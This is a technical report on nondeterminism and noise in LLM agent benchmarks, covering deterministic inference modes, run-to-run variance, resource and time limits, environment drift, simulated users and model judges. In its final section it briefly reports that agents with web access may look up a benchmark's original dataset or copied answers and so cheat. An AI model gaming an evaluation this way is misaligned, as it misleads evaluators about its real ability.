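Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. Its sums run over all the earlier tokens, so they grow with the conversation, and a kernel that never splits them becomes very slow. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250, but use a different number of blocks when the load changes. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the block size instead of the number of blocks. With a block size of 256, it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three full blocks and one of 232.

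The engine also has to treat cached and new tokens alike. With a block size of 32, an engine that handles 80 cached tokens separately from 48 new ones needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs four. Putting the new tokens into the cache before the calculation starts gives four blocks in both cases.

To measure how much deterministic inference slows generation, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds.

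### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both engines have since built such kernels into optional modes, which an evaluator switches on when starting the server. Their coverage has improved but still has gaps.

In November 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described the mode as a beta feature. An earlier version of the page listed only Nvidia's H and B series, such as the H100. The mode now also supports older Nvidia chips such as the A100, several AMD Instinct chips and Intel GPUs. The developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and many versions of Qwen and Llama. It works across several GPUs, except for models whose internal dimensions aren't multiples of certain numbers. In August 2026, the developers' task list, vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), still included support for reusing cached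 prompts and for speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation.

At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet work for mixture-of-experts models and was deterministic only on one or two GPUs, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a mixture-of-experts model among its examples. Caching works in this mode with most attention kernels, but not with FlashInfer.

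SGLang's mode also makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero, using seed 42 for every request unless the evaluator sets another. Seeded results may still vary if the server batches requests that use different decoding methods. Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. This could easily happen in an evaluation that runs an agent at temperature 1 and a judge model at temperature zero on the same server.

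Qin and colleagues tested both modes in September 2026 by varying the batch, how the prompt was split into chunks, the use of the cache, and whether the model wrote a text or read it back. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in every comparison, including those with cached prompts. SGLang's mode did too with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between writing a text and reading it back. With Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both modes produced mismatches in every category. An evaluator who needs identical tokens should therefore first test the exact model and configuration, including on cached, multi-step conversations like the agent's.

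### What determinism costs

LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode with two of its attention kernels, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's deterministic mode took more than twice as long as standard vLLM. Xin and colleagues tested larger models under a range of loads and reported that SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as the standard version, while vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures came from servers that received requests faster than they could process them, so a small evaluation is unlikely to slow down that much.

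Faster methods exist in research software. *BlockLock* keeps the shape of the batch constant without changing the kernels, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time. *CoRun* (2026) also gives the kernels a repeatable shape, by padding the batches. Gond and colleagues generate tokens in the normal, fast way, then check them with a fixed order of addition and regenerate any that differ. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels but stop the engine from switching between them when the batch changes. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard engines.

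### Other hardware and closed services

A deterministic mode makes results repeatable only on the same hardware and software. GPU generations differ in how their circuits add numbers, and a new version of a software library may use a different kernel. The same downloaded model can therefore produce different text on a different chip, even with the same settings.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested whether LayerCast solves this problem. They ran seven matrix multiplications on A100, L40S and H100 chips, and none gave identical results on all three. The differences were tiny, so LayerCast makes changed tokens rare without ruling them out. Their own kernels, which fix the order of addition for all three chips, gave identical results every time and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But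 these kernels cover only multiplications by the model's weights and leave out operations such as attention.

The same researchers also found that the prompt itself can change between runs. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the model received a different prompt when their tests ran past midnight. As a result, up to 37.6% of the answers diverged when they would otherwise have matched. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

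Users of a closed API, or of an open-weight model on someone else's server, cannot switch on a deterministic mode unless the provider offers one. Sending requests one at a time does not help, because other customers' requests may share the batch. Computational overhead need not prevent a provider from offering such a mode. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, and reports that batch-invariant attention adds negligible overhead during text generation. In January 2026, however, Gond and colleagues observed that deterministic inference was still used mainly for debugging and verification.

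This complicates comparisons between open-weight and closed models. If evaluators run the open-weight model on their own server in deterministic mode, its greedy results may be identical in every run, while the closed model's results vary. That difference comes from how the models are served, so it is not evidence that either model is more reliable.

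## How one different token changes the outcome of a task

When a model answers a single question, it can often word its response differently and still reach the same answer. In Xin and colleagues' tests, server load often changed the text of a solution to a mathematics problem but rarely changed the final answer. Wording can matter more for an agent, because some of its text is run as commands, and their results become part of the next prompt.

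### From a token to a failed repair

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to change Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. In two trials at temperature zero, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th token, one trial continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

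The first commands then differed too. Both trials used the search program `rg`, but one searched only the file `paginator.py`, whose location the model had assumed, while the other searched the whole directory. The searches returned different text for the model to use in its next step. After the narrow search, the agent edited the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the trial failed. After the wider search, the agent examined the code more carefully, found the right place and passed.

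Once the agent has edited a file, the two trials differ in their containers as well as their conversations. Even if the model later writes the same command in both trials, such as one that runs the tests, the results can differ.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the change at token 94, but a single pair of trials can't establish that. The faulty edit came later, and the trials could have diverged further at any token in between. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

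*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a similar test at the end of the trajectory. The researchers kept the evidence an agent had gathered on AgentClinic, a medical diagnosis benchmark, and had the model regenerate its conclusion several times. The outcome usually stayed the same, but for weaker models, success and failure were about equally likely in a substantial minority of trials. Two trials can therefore match almost to the end and still get different grades.

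### How long two trajectories stay identical

Suppose two trials have matched so far, and the probability that they differ at the next token is q. If q is the same at every token, the probability that they are still identical after L tokens is

(1 − q)^L.

With q = 0.0001, two answers of 1,000 tokens match about 90% of the time, two trajectories of 20,000 tokens about 14% of the time, and two trajectories of 100,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. A server that looks almost deterministic on short answers may therefore hardly ever reproduce a long agent trajectory.

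The formula is only an illustration, since q varies widely within a text. There is almost no choice of token in the middle of a file name, but there may be several good ones at the start of a sentence.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured where trajectories actually diverge. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each at its developer's recommended temperature and at zero. For their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was as follows:

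| Model | Recommended temperature | First difference at that temperature | First difference at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | token 5 | token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | token 9 | token 32 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | token 115 | token 212 |

These medians cover only pairs of trials that diverged. A median of 56 corresponds to a q of about 1.2%, more than 100 times the value in the example above. Temperature zero delayed the first difference for every model, but all the medians still fell within the first 1% of the trajectory.

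### The spread across ten runs

The same experiment measured how much the scores varied. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the three models on nano-agent and on R2E-Gym, a scaffold with more features, at both temperatures. Each of these 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation across the ten runs:

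| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

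The best and worst of the ten runs differed by as little as 2.2 percentage points (Qwen3-32B on nano-agent at temperature 0.6) and as much as 6.0 points (Devstral-2 at temperature zero). Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym at temperature zero scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. A researcher who got the worst of these runs before changing a prompt and the best one afterwards would see a 5.4-point gain even if the change had no effect.

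At temperature zero, the standard deviation was higher for four of the six pairs and no lower for the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. Temperature zero probably didn't reduce the variation because a delay of 23 to 97 tokens still leaves nearly the whole trajectory free to vary.

Temperature can matter more in other settings. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes repeated runs of clinical agents built on a Qwen and a Llama model. For both models, the agents' actions, sets of medical orders and resulting verdicts differed between runs significantly more often at the higher temperature. A low temperature may therefore help an evaluator who wants consistent actions, even though it did not make benchmark scores steadier in the coding experiment.

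A benchmark score varies much less than the results on individual tasks, because unexpected successes offset unexpected failures. On a 500-task benchmark, a standard deviation of 1.5 points is 7.5 tasks, but 225 tasks that each had a 50% chance of success would produce the same figure. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that at least one of five trials succeeds on 52.9% of tasks and that all five succeed on 15.5%, so five trials would include both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. The corresponding share for Devstral-2 on nano-agent is 27.1%.

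### How temperature zero changes the average score

Setting the temperature to zero changed DeepSWE-preview's average score much more than its spread. The average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% on R2E-Gym, the scaffold its developers used to train it. Devstral-2's averages changed by half a point or less, which was not statistically significant. Qwen3-32B's average did not change on nano-agent and fell by 1.6 points on R2E-Gym, close to the smallest difference ten runs can detect.

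Running every model at temperature zero would have changed the ranking. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding agents, beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points on R2E-Gym when both run at their recommended temperatures, but loses to it by 3.1 points when both run at zero. A researcher who tested only at zero might conclude that the fine-tuning had made the model worse at coding. On the same benchmark, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 are practically tied at their recommended temperatures, but Devstral-2 leads by 16 points at zero.

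Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that randomness helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems because it lets the model explore. Greedy decoding may also have made the model repeat itself, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. In either case, a comparison at temperature zero measures how well the models work with greedy decoding, which may matter little to someone who will run them at the recommended settings.

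The effect is especially a problem in comparisons with closed models whose temperature users cannot set. If an evaluator runs DeepSWE-preview at temperature zero and a closed model at its default, DeepSWE-preview scores 11 to 15 points lower than it would at its recommended temperature. The evaluator can check for this by also running the open-weight models at their recommended temperatures. If the order of the models changes, the ranking depends on the temperature setting.

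These results come from one benchmark of Python repairs and three open-weight models. Bjarnason and colleagues tested no closed models, so it remains unknown how large the temperature effect is on closed models that still accept the setting. Part of the spread may also come from the containers the agents worked in.

Both scaffolds also kept the whole conversation, whereas many agents in daily use summarise earlier steps to save space. Summaries could increase the variation, because the model writes them and may keep a crucial error message in one trial but leave it out in another. They could also reduce it by discarding irrelevant differences in wording. Bjarnason and colleagues leave this question to future work.

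### Different tools and different arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) removed the environment as a source of variation by using ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The tools handled jobs such as searching email and booking meetings. Six hosted models attempted each of 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, producing 1,140 trajectories. Five of the models were closed (four from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4), and the sixth was the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

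Yagubyan compared the order of tools in each pair of trials by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tools into the other. The similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of that count to the length of the longer list. For example, if an agent searches email, looks up a contact and books a meeting in one trial, but skips the contact lookup in another, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average score was 0.87. The arguments, such as the search terms or the text of a message, were less consistent. On average, 69% of the argument values matched between two calls at the same step. The agents' final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

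Agents failed more often when their choice of tools varied between trials. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task by how consistent their tool sequences were. The more consistent half succeeded in 90.2% of trials, and the less consistent half in 61.2%. The consistency of the tools' arguments was not significantly related to success. This doesn't show that changing tools causes failures, since a difficult or vague task could lead to both. Arguments matched less often on deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", than on precise ones.

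The Django case shows why the result on arguments may not apply to coding agents. Both trials called the same shell tool and differed only in the argument, which contained the search command. An agent that works mostly through a shell makes many of its important decisions in the arguments. In Yagubyan's tasks, many argument variations were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a case-insensitive search.

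Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two tool calls. This is weaker evidence of early divergence than Bjarnason and colleagues' token positions, because even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, which left little room for later differences.

Llama's tool order was the least consistent, with a similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.87 to 0.92 for the closed models. But Llama was the only open-weight model in the study and cannot represent all open-weight models, and every model tested is now several generations old.

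### Repeated runs of frontier closed models

Newer closed models also give different results when they repeat a task. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on each of 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Results moved between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5 and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they ran the graders five times on the same saved files, the verdicts never changed, so the variation came from the agents' work.

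The average over all tasks hardly changed because improvements and declines cancelled out. But tasks that an agent had passed in the original run tended to score lower when repeated, and tasks it had failed tended to score higher. Chance would be expected to produce this pattern, since some passes in any single run are lucky.

Sediqin and colleagues found similar instability in public results from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Depending on the model, 27% to 42% of tasks had both passes and failures across five runs. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the 66 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those 43 at least once in later runs.

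Measurements of instability also need to be repeated. In one set of five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In another set, with the same configuration and 50 of the same tasks, it changed band on 46%.

A longer series of repeats comes from a benchmark of customer-service and office-support tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each model 20 trials at each of 507 tasks. The results for three of them were:

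| Model | Succeeds in a single trial (pass@1) | Succeeds in all 20 trials (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 (open-weight) | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 51.70% | 10.93% |

If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing every task, it would pass all 20 trials of a given task only 0.03% of the time. It actually passed nearly half of the tasks in every trial, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 showed the same concentration. The agent passed 15 of 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

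Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on pass@1 but by 30 points on pass^20, a difference in reliability that a single run per task can't show. Results for three models aren't enough to establish a general difference between closed and open-weight models, and some of the variation may come from the simulated user, whose replies can differ between trials.

Variation also depends on the kind of task. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six research problems. Gains from ordinary engineering were similar in every run. But on one problem, PFDelta, a large improvement depended on an unusual reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs.

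### When the order of models survives

A single run can still separate models whose pass rates differ widely. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate parts of user interfaces, ran four small closed models twice on 278 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points between runs, and the main rankings stayed the same. Two runs probably understate how much the pass rates can vary, but the differences between models were much larger than the differences between runs.

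In *EvoWeb* (2026), the same amount of noise matters for some comparisons between models and not for others. The benchmark gives coding agents ten successive requests to change a web application, using a scaffold that shortens the earlier conversation. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The 0.001 gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is therefore meaningless, but the gaps of at least 0.05 between groups of models are harder to attribute to chance. The researchers ran each open-weight model only once, so the variation in those models' scores is unknown.

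Even three runs per agent may give the wrong order when agents perform almost equally well. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of scaffold and hosted open-weight model 52 times. Repeated runs of one combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, while the best and worst combinations' averages differed by only 0.0095. When combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

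## What the environment and the grader add

An agent's second run can turn out differently even when the model is run deterministically, because much of the agent's prompt comes from outside the model. When a coding agent runs a project's tests, the test program may print "3 passed in 0.41s" in one trial and "3 passed in 0.43s" in the next. The two prompts then differ by a digit, and determinism guarantees the same output only for identical prompts.

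The environment can cause much larger differences. A container may run out of memory, a website may change its layout, or a simulated customer may leave out an order number. The grader may also give different verdicts on the same work.

### Memory and processors

Containers share physical machines, so the evaluator has to decide how much memory and how many processor cores each one may use. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, has separate settings for the amount reserved for a container and the most it may use. Kubernetes kills a container whose memory use exceeds the upper limit. If the two settings are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end a trial that was going well.

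Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends resources for each of its 89 tasks. Anthropic's cluster reserved the recommended amounts and also enforced them as a hard limit, while the leaderboard's hosting service let containers exceed them temporarily.

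In an experiment from February 2026, Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

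Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. This barely improved the score, because most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway. Above that level, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points but the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot explain the whole gain. The additional memory also let the agent do things it couldn't do before, such as install large packages or run memory-intensive tests.

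One task, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing several large data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models code the mathematics themselves with only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that choose lighter tools, and a generous limit removes that advantage. The memory setting alone may decide which of two models passes, even if both could fit the network.

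The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's tasks ten times each and raised the available memory to as much as five times the baseline, which increased the score by 1.54 points. Repairing a Python library usually needs less memory than the work in Terminal-Bench. Other Claude models showed the same trend to varying degrees, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. The experiment therefore does not show whether a tight memory limit would lower the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones.

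Anthropic recommends specifying both the reservation and the hard limit for each task, with enough of a gap between them to absorb spikes. Evaluators can choose the gap by checking that scores at the two ends agree within noise, as scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did when the limit was three times the reservation. The gap may still affect scores, since they varied by just under 2 points within that range. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

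### Time limits and slow services

Many benchmarks also limit a trial's wall-clock time, which includes the time the agent spends waiting for the model. Suppose a task has a 30-minute limit and an agent needs 90 steps to solve it. If each command takes 5 seconds and each model reply takes 12, the agent finishes in 25.5 minutes. If the service is busy and replies take 18 seconds, the same 90 steps take 34.5 minutes, and the agent fails even though the model produced exactly the same tokens.

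Deterministic inference can cause the same failure. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, at which the agent in this example would need 31.6 minutes. An evaluator who turns the mode on to make an open-weight model's results repeatable may therefore lower the model's score.

Anthropic's engineers have noticed anecdotally that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because API response times vary with traffic, but the company has not measured the effect. The evidence that time limits matter is much better. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. These figures exclude trials that ended in infrastructure errors, such as provider interruptions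 and container crashes, which made up about 27% of the original data.

The same researchers then extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the standard. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. The extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap fell from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly helped the models finish sooner, though results from the standard limit alone might have suggested that it helped them solve harder problems.

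Time limits also complicate comparisons between open-weight and closed models. With Terminus-2, timeouts were especially common for Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Buchanan and colleagues ran the three open-weight models through Together AI, a hosting company, and GPT-5.4 mini through OpenAI's own API. A timeout could come from a slow service, a model that takes many steps, or both. With more time, the Qwen and Gemma models solved many more tasks but still levelled off below the larger models, so the time limit explained only part of the gap.

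An evaluator can reduce the effect of response time on pass rates by setting a time limit that agents rarely reach, or by stopping the clock while the agent waits for a reply. Dedicated hardware keeps response times steadier, but users of a closed API usually cannot arrange that. Customers who care about speed learn more from a separate measure of it than from a pass rate that combines speed with ability.

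### Packages and websites that change

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of its files. Terminal-Bench 2.0 kept its images fixed, but the containers still had internet access, so a task could break because of drift (changes such as a new package version or an edited web page).

Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks and repaired 28. They found drift in 12, inadequate resources or other environment faults in 8, and instructions that did not match the tests in 16; some tasks had more than one of these problems. The release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) list nine cases of drift instead of 12. The repaired benchmark was released in May 2026 as version 2.1.

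Some of the repairs had large effects. The average pass rate on the task caffe-cifar-10 rose from 5% to 69% after changes to its instructions, tests and resource limits. On overfull-hbox, a typesetting task, the rate fell from 53% to 37%. A faulty build had left that task's tests in version 2.0 without the correct answer to compare against, so they had accepted wrong outputs. When Buchanan and colleagues reran 19 agents on both versions, scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The repairs therefore affected scores more than the broad ranking, although they could change the order of agents with close scores.

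Corrected tests produced the largest gains, so not all of that change came from the environment. An earlier set of repairs by the Chinese developer Z.ai gives a cleaner estimate of the environment's effect, with environment fixes alone reported to raise Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One fix installed a package whose absence had crashed Claude Code. Such a fault penalises any model that uses the affected scaffold.

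Live websites can also block the agents that browse them. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that some sites in WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 websites, presented CAPTCHAs or blocked the evaluators' IP addresses. The researchers rotated their addresses and used Bing for every task that depended on Google. Someone who repeats the evaluation from another network may meet different blocks, even if the websites have not changed.

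The strictest remedy is to put everything the task needs into the image and disconnect the network, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified. If a task needs the web, evaluators can give agents a stored copy of the relevant pages. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, 2025) uses such a copy, called RetroSearch. Some tasks are too unstable to keep. According to Snorkel AI, a company that contributed to Terminal-Bench, version 2.0 dropped a task that involved downloading a YouTube video because nobody could reproduce it reliably.

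Rerunning a known correct solution is a cheap way to detect drift. If a solution that passed last month now fails, the environment or the tests have changed. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check because the cheaper language models they tried as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted.

### Terminal-Bench after version 2.1

For version 2.1, the maintainers raised tight resource limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed. Version 3.0 followed in July 2026 with 74 new tasks. It runs the agent and the grader in separate containers and saves the agent's files before grading, so the maintainers can correct a faulty test and regrade the saved files. It also tells each agent how much time it has.

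In August 2026, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's calibration method. The maintainers ran the tasks with ample spare resources and then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now gets eight hours, and frontier models rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did in the calibration runs. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Version 4.0 was still current on 1 October 2026. On that date, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) recorded that the company had stopped running the older benchmark on new models.

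An eight-hour limit removes most of the penalty for a slow service. It also gives an agent that needs seven hours the same credit as one that needs ten minutes, so readers who care about speed need to check the running times too.

### Users played by a model

Some benchmarks test how an agent deals with a customer. In the τ-bench family, a second language model plays the customer and follows private instructions, for example to return an item from an earlier order. Its replies become part of the agent's prompt, so any randomness in them can affect the agent's behavior.

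Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how much the choice of user model matters. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven different models play the user in the same 375 tasks. The agent's average success rate across the four subject areas ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Within each area, the lowest and highest results were:

| Area | Tasks | Lowest success rate (user model) | Highest success rate (user model) |
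|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3% (Gemma-26B) | 96.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 92.0% (Qwen3.6-35B) |
| Retail | 114 | 58.8% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 88.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 45.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Each user model was used in only one trial per task, so chance could explain the small range in banking, but it could hardly explain a 30-point range over 114 retail tasks.

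Some simulated users also made the agent's work easier by volunteering information. The instructions tell them to wait until the agent asks, but one opened a conversation by giving its name and phone number. Volunteering information changed the success rate little on average, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful trials. Users that gave up early or strayed from their goal were less common, but they lowered the success rate by 51.5 points on average.

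An evaluator can keep the simulated user the same for every agent by using the same user model, with the same version, prompt and settings. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own server is the safest choice, because a company can retire a hosted one. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of this type, considered only open-weight models that fit on eight H100 chips, and chose GLM-5.2 after comparing how often each one made mistakes in the role. It also checked that GLM-5.2 made no fewer mistakes when the agent was GLM-5.2 too, since a user model that cooperated better with an agent running the same model would bias the comparison.

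Even a completely frozen simulated user may behave unlike real customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a GPT-4o agent about 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs with a simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation. Part of this may be due to chance, because five runs can't distinguish an impossible task from one the agent solves occasionally. The differences are still large enough to make a simulated success rate an unreliable forecast for real customers.

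### Graders that are models

Changing the model used as a judge can change the scores even when the agents' work stays the same. *MiroEval* (2026) compares six systems that research a question and write a report. When the researchers replaced their GPT judge with a Gemini one on 70 of the tasks, the systems' overall scores rose by 13.2 to 16.9 points, but their order stayed the same. Scores from different judges therefore do not belong in the same table, and *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) gives the same warning after a similar test.

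LLM judges can disagree even when they only have to give a pass or fail verdict. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge checked the same 9,874 items and disagreed on 715 of them, or 7%. Qwen gave the pass in 648 of those cases, so the overall pass rate was 88% with Qwen as judge and 82% with DeepSeek.

A judge model can also give the same output different scores on repeated runs. *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark of data-engineering tasks, had two models score each of an agent's outputs three times. The scores for one output had a standard deviation of 6.35 points with GLM 5.2 and 1.99 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the worst case exceeded 55 points. The benchmark instead grades with scripts that run the agent's work on a real database and check the results row by row.

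If a task needs a model as judge, the evaluator can keep the judge's version and prompt fixed and combine several verdicts. *Surfer 2* used a majority vote of three GPT-4o calls. Saving each agent's finished work also helps, because one new judge can then regrade all the agents if the original is no longer available.

A frozen judge may still grade agents unequally. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent trajectories graded by experts. Three judges correctly marked as successes 84% to 88% of the successful trajectories in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes many steps would therefore lose credit for tasks it had completed, and repeating the grading with the same judge would not correct this.

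Correcting for a judge's known error rate works only if the judge errs at the same rate on the agent being evaluated. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this on three benchmarks and found that using error rates measured on another agent could make the estimate worse than no correction. It is safer to have people grade a sample of each agent's trajectories, including long ones.

### Flaky and faulty tests

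Test programs are usually more consistent than model judges, but some are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on another with identical code. For example, a test may wait two seconds for a web server to start, which is long enough on an idle machine but may be too short when 50 other trials are running on it.

A single successful check before release won't reveal such a problem. A Terminal-Bench contributor writing for Snorkel AI found flaky tests by running reference solutions and their tests in parallel and back to back. Developers can then replace the fixed wait with a check that the server is ready, and give the grader its own container so that the agent's leftover processes don't interfere.

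Tests can also be wrong in the same way every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details the task description never mentions, while others check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

Grading errors can reverse a comparison between an open-weight and a closed model. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL scores higher than GPT-4o under the official rules. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* ranked GPT-4o higher because they counted many of its successes that the rules had missed. Repeating the evaluation with the same rules would reproduce the wrong order.

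### How much to freeze

Yagubyan's simulated tools are about as repeatable as an environment can be. But they never time out or change their format, so an agent that can't recover from a broken tool isn't penalized. Freezing an environment removes some of the difficulties agents face in daily use, and models may differ in how well they handle those difficulties.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers chose realism over repeatability when they left version 3.0 connected to the internet, arguing that agents perform best with all their tools. They ask agents not to search for solutions to the tasks and describe this instruction as surprisingly effective. Epoch AI, however, warns that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

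The case for freezing the environment is stronger when comparing models. Epoch AI considers the environment's influence moderate compared with the scaffold's, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. But a moderate effect of 2 or 3 points is enough to reverse many published rankings, and drift can systematically favour one group of models. If a team tests its open-weight models in March and its closed models in June, any website changes in between affect only the closed models' results.

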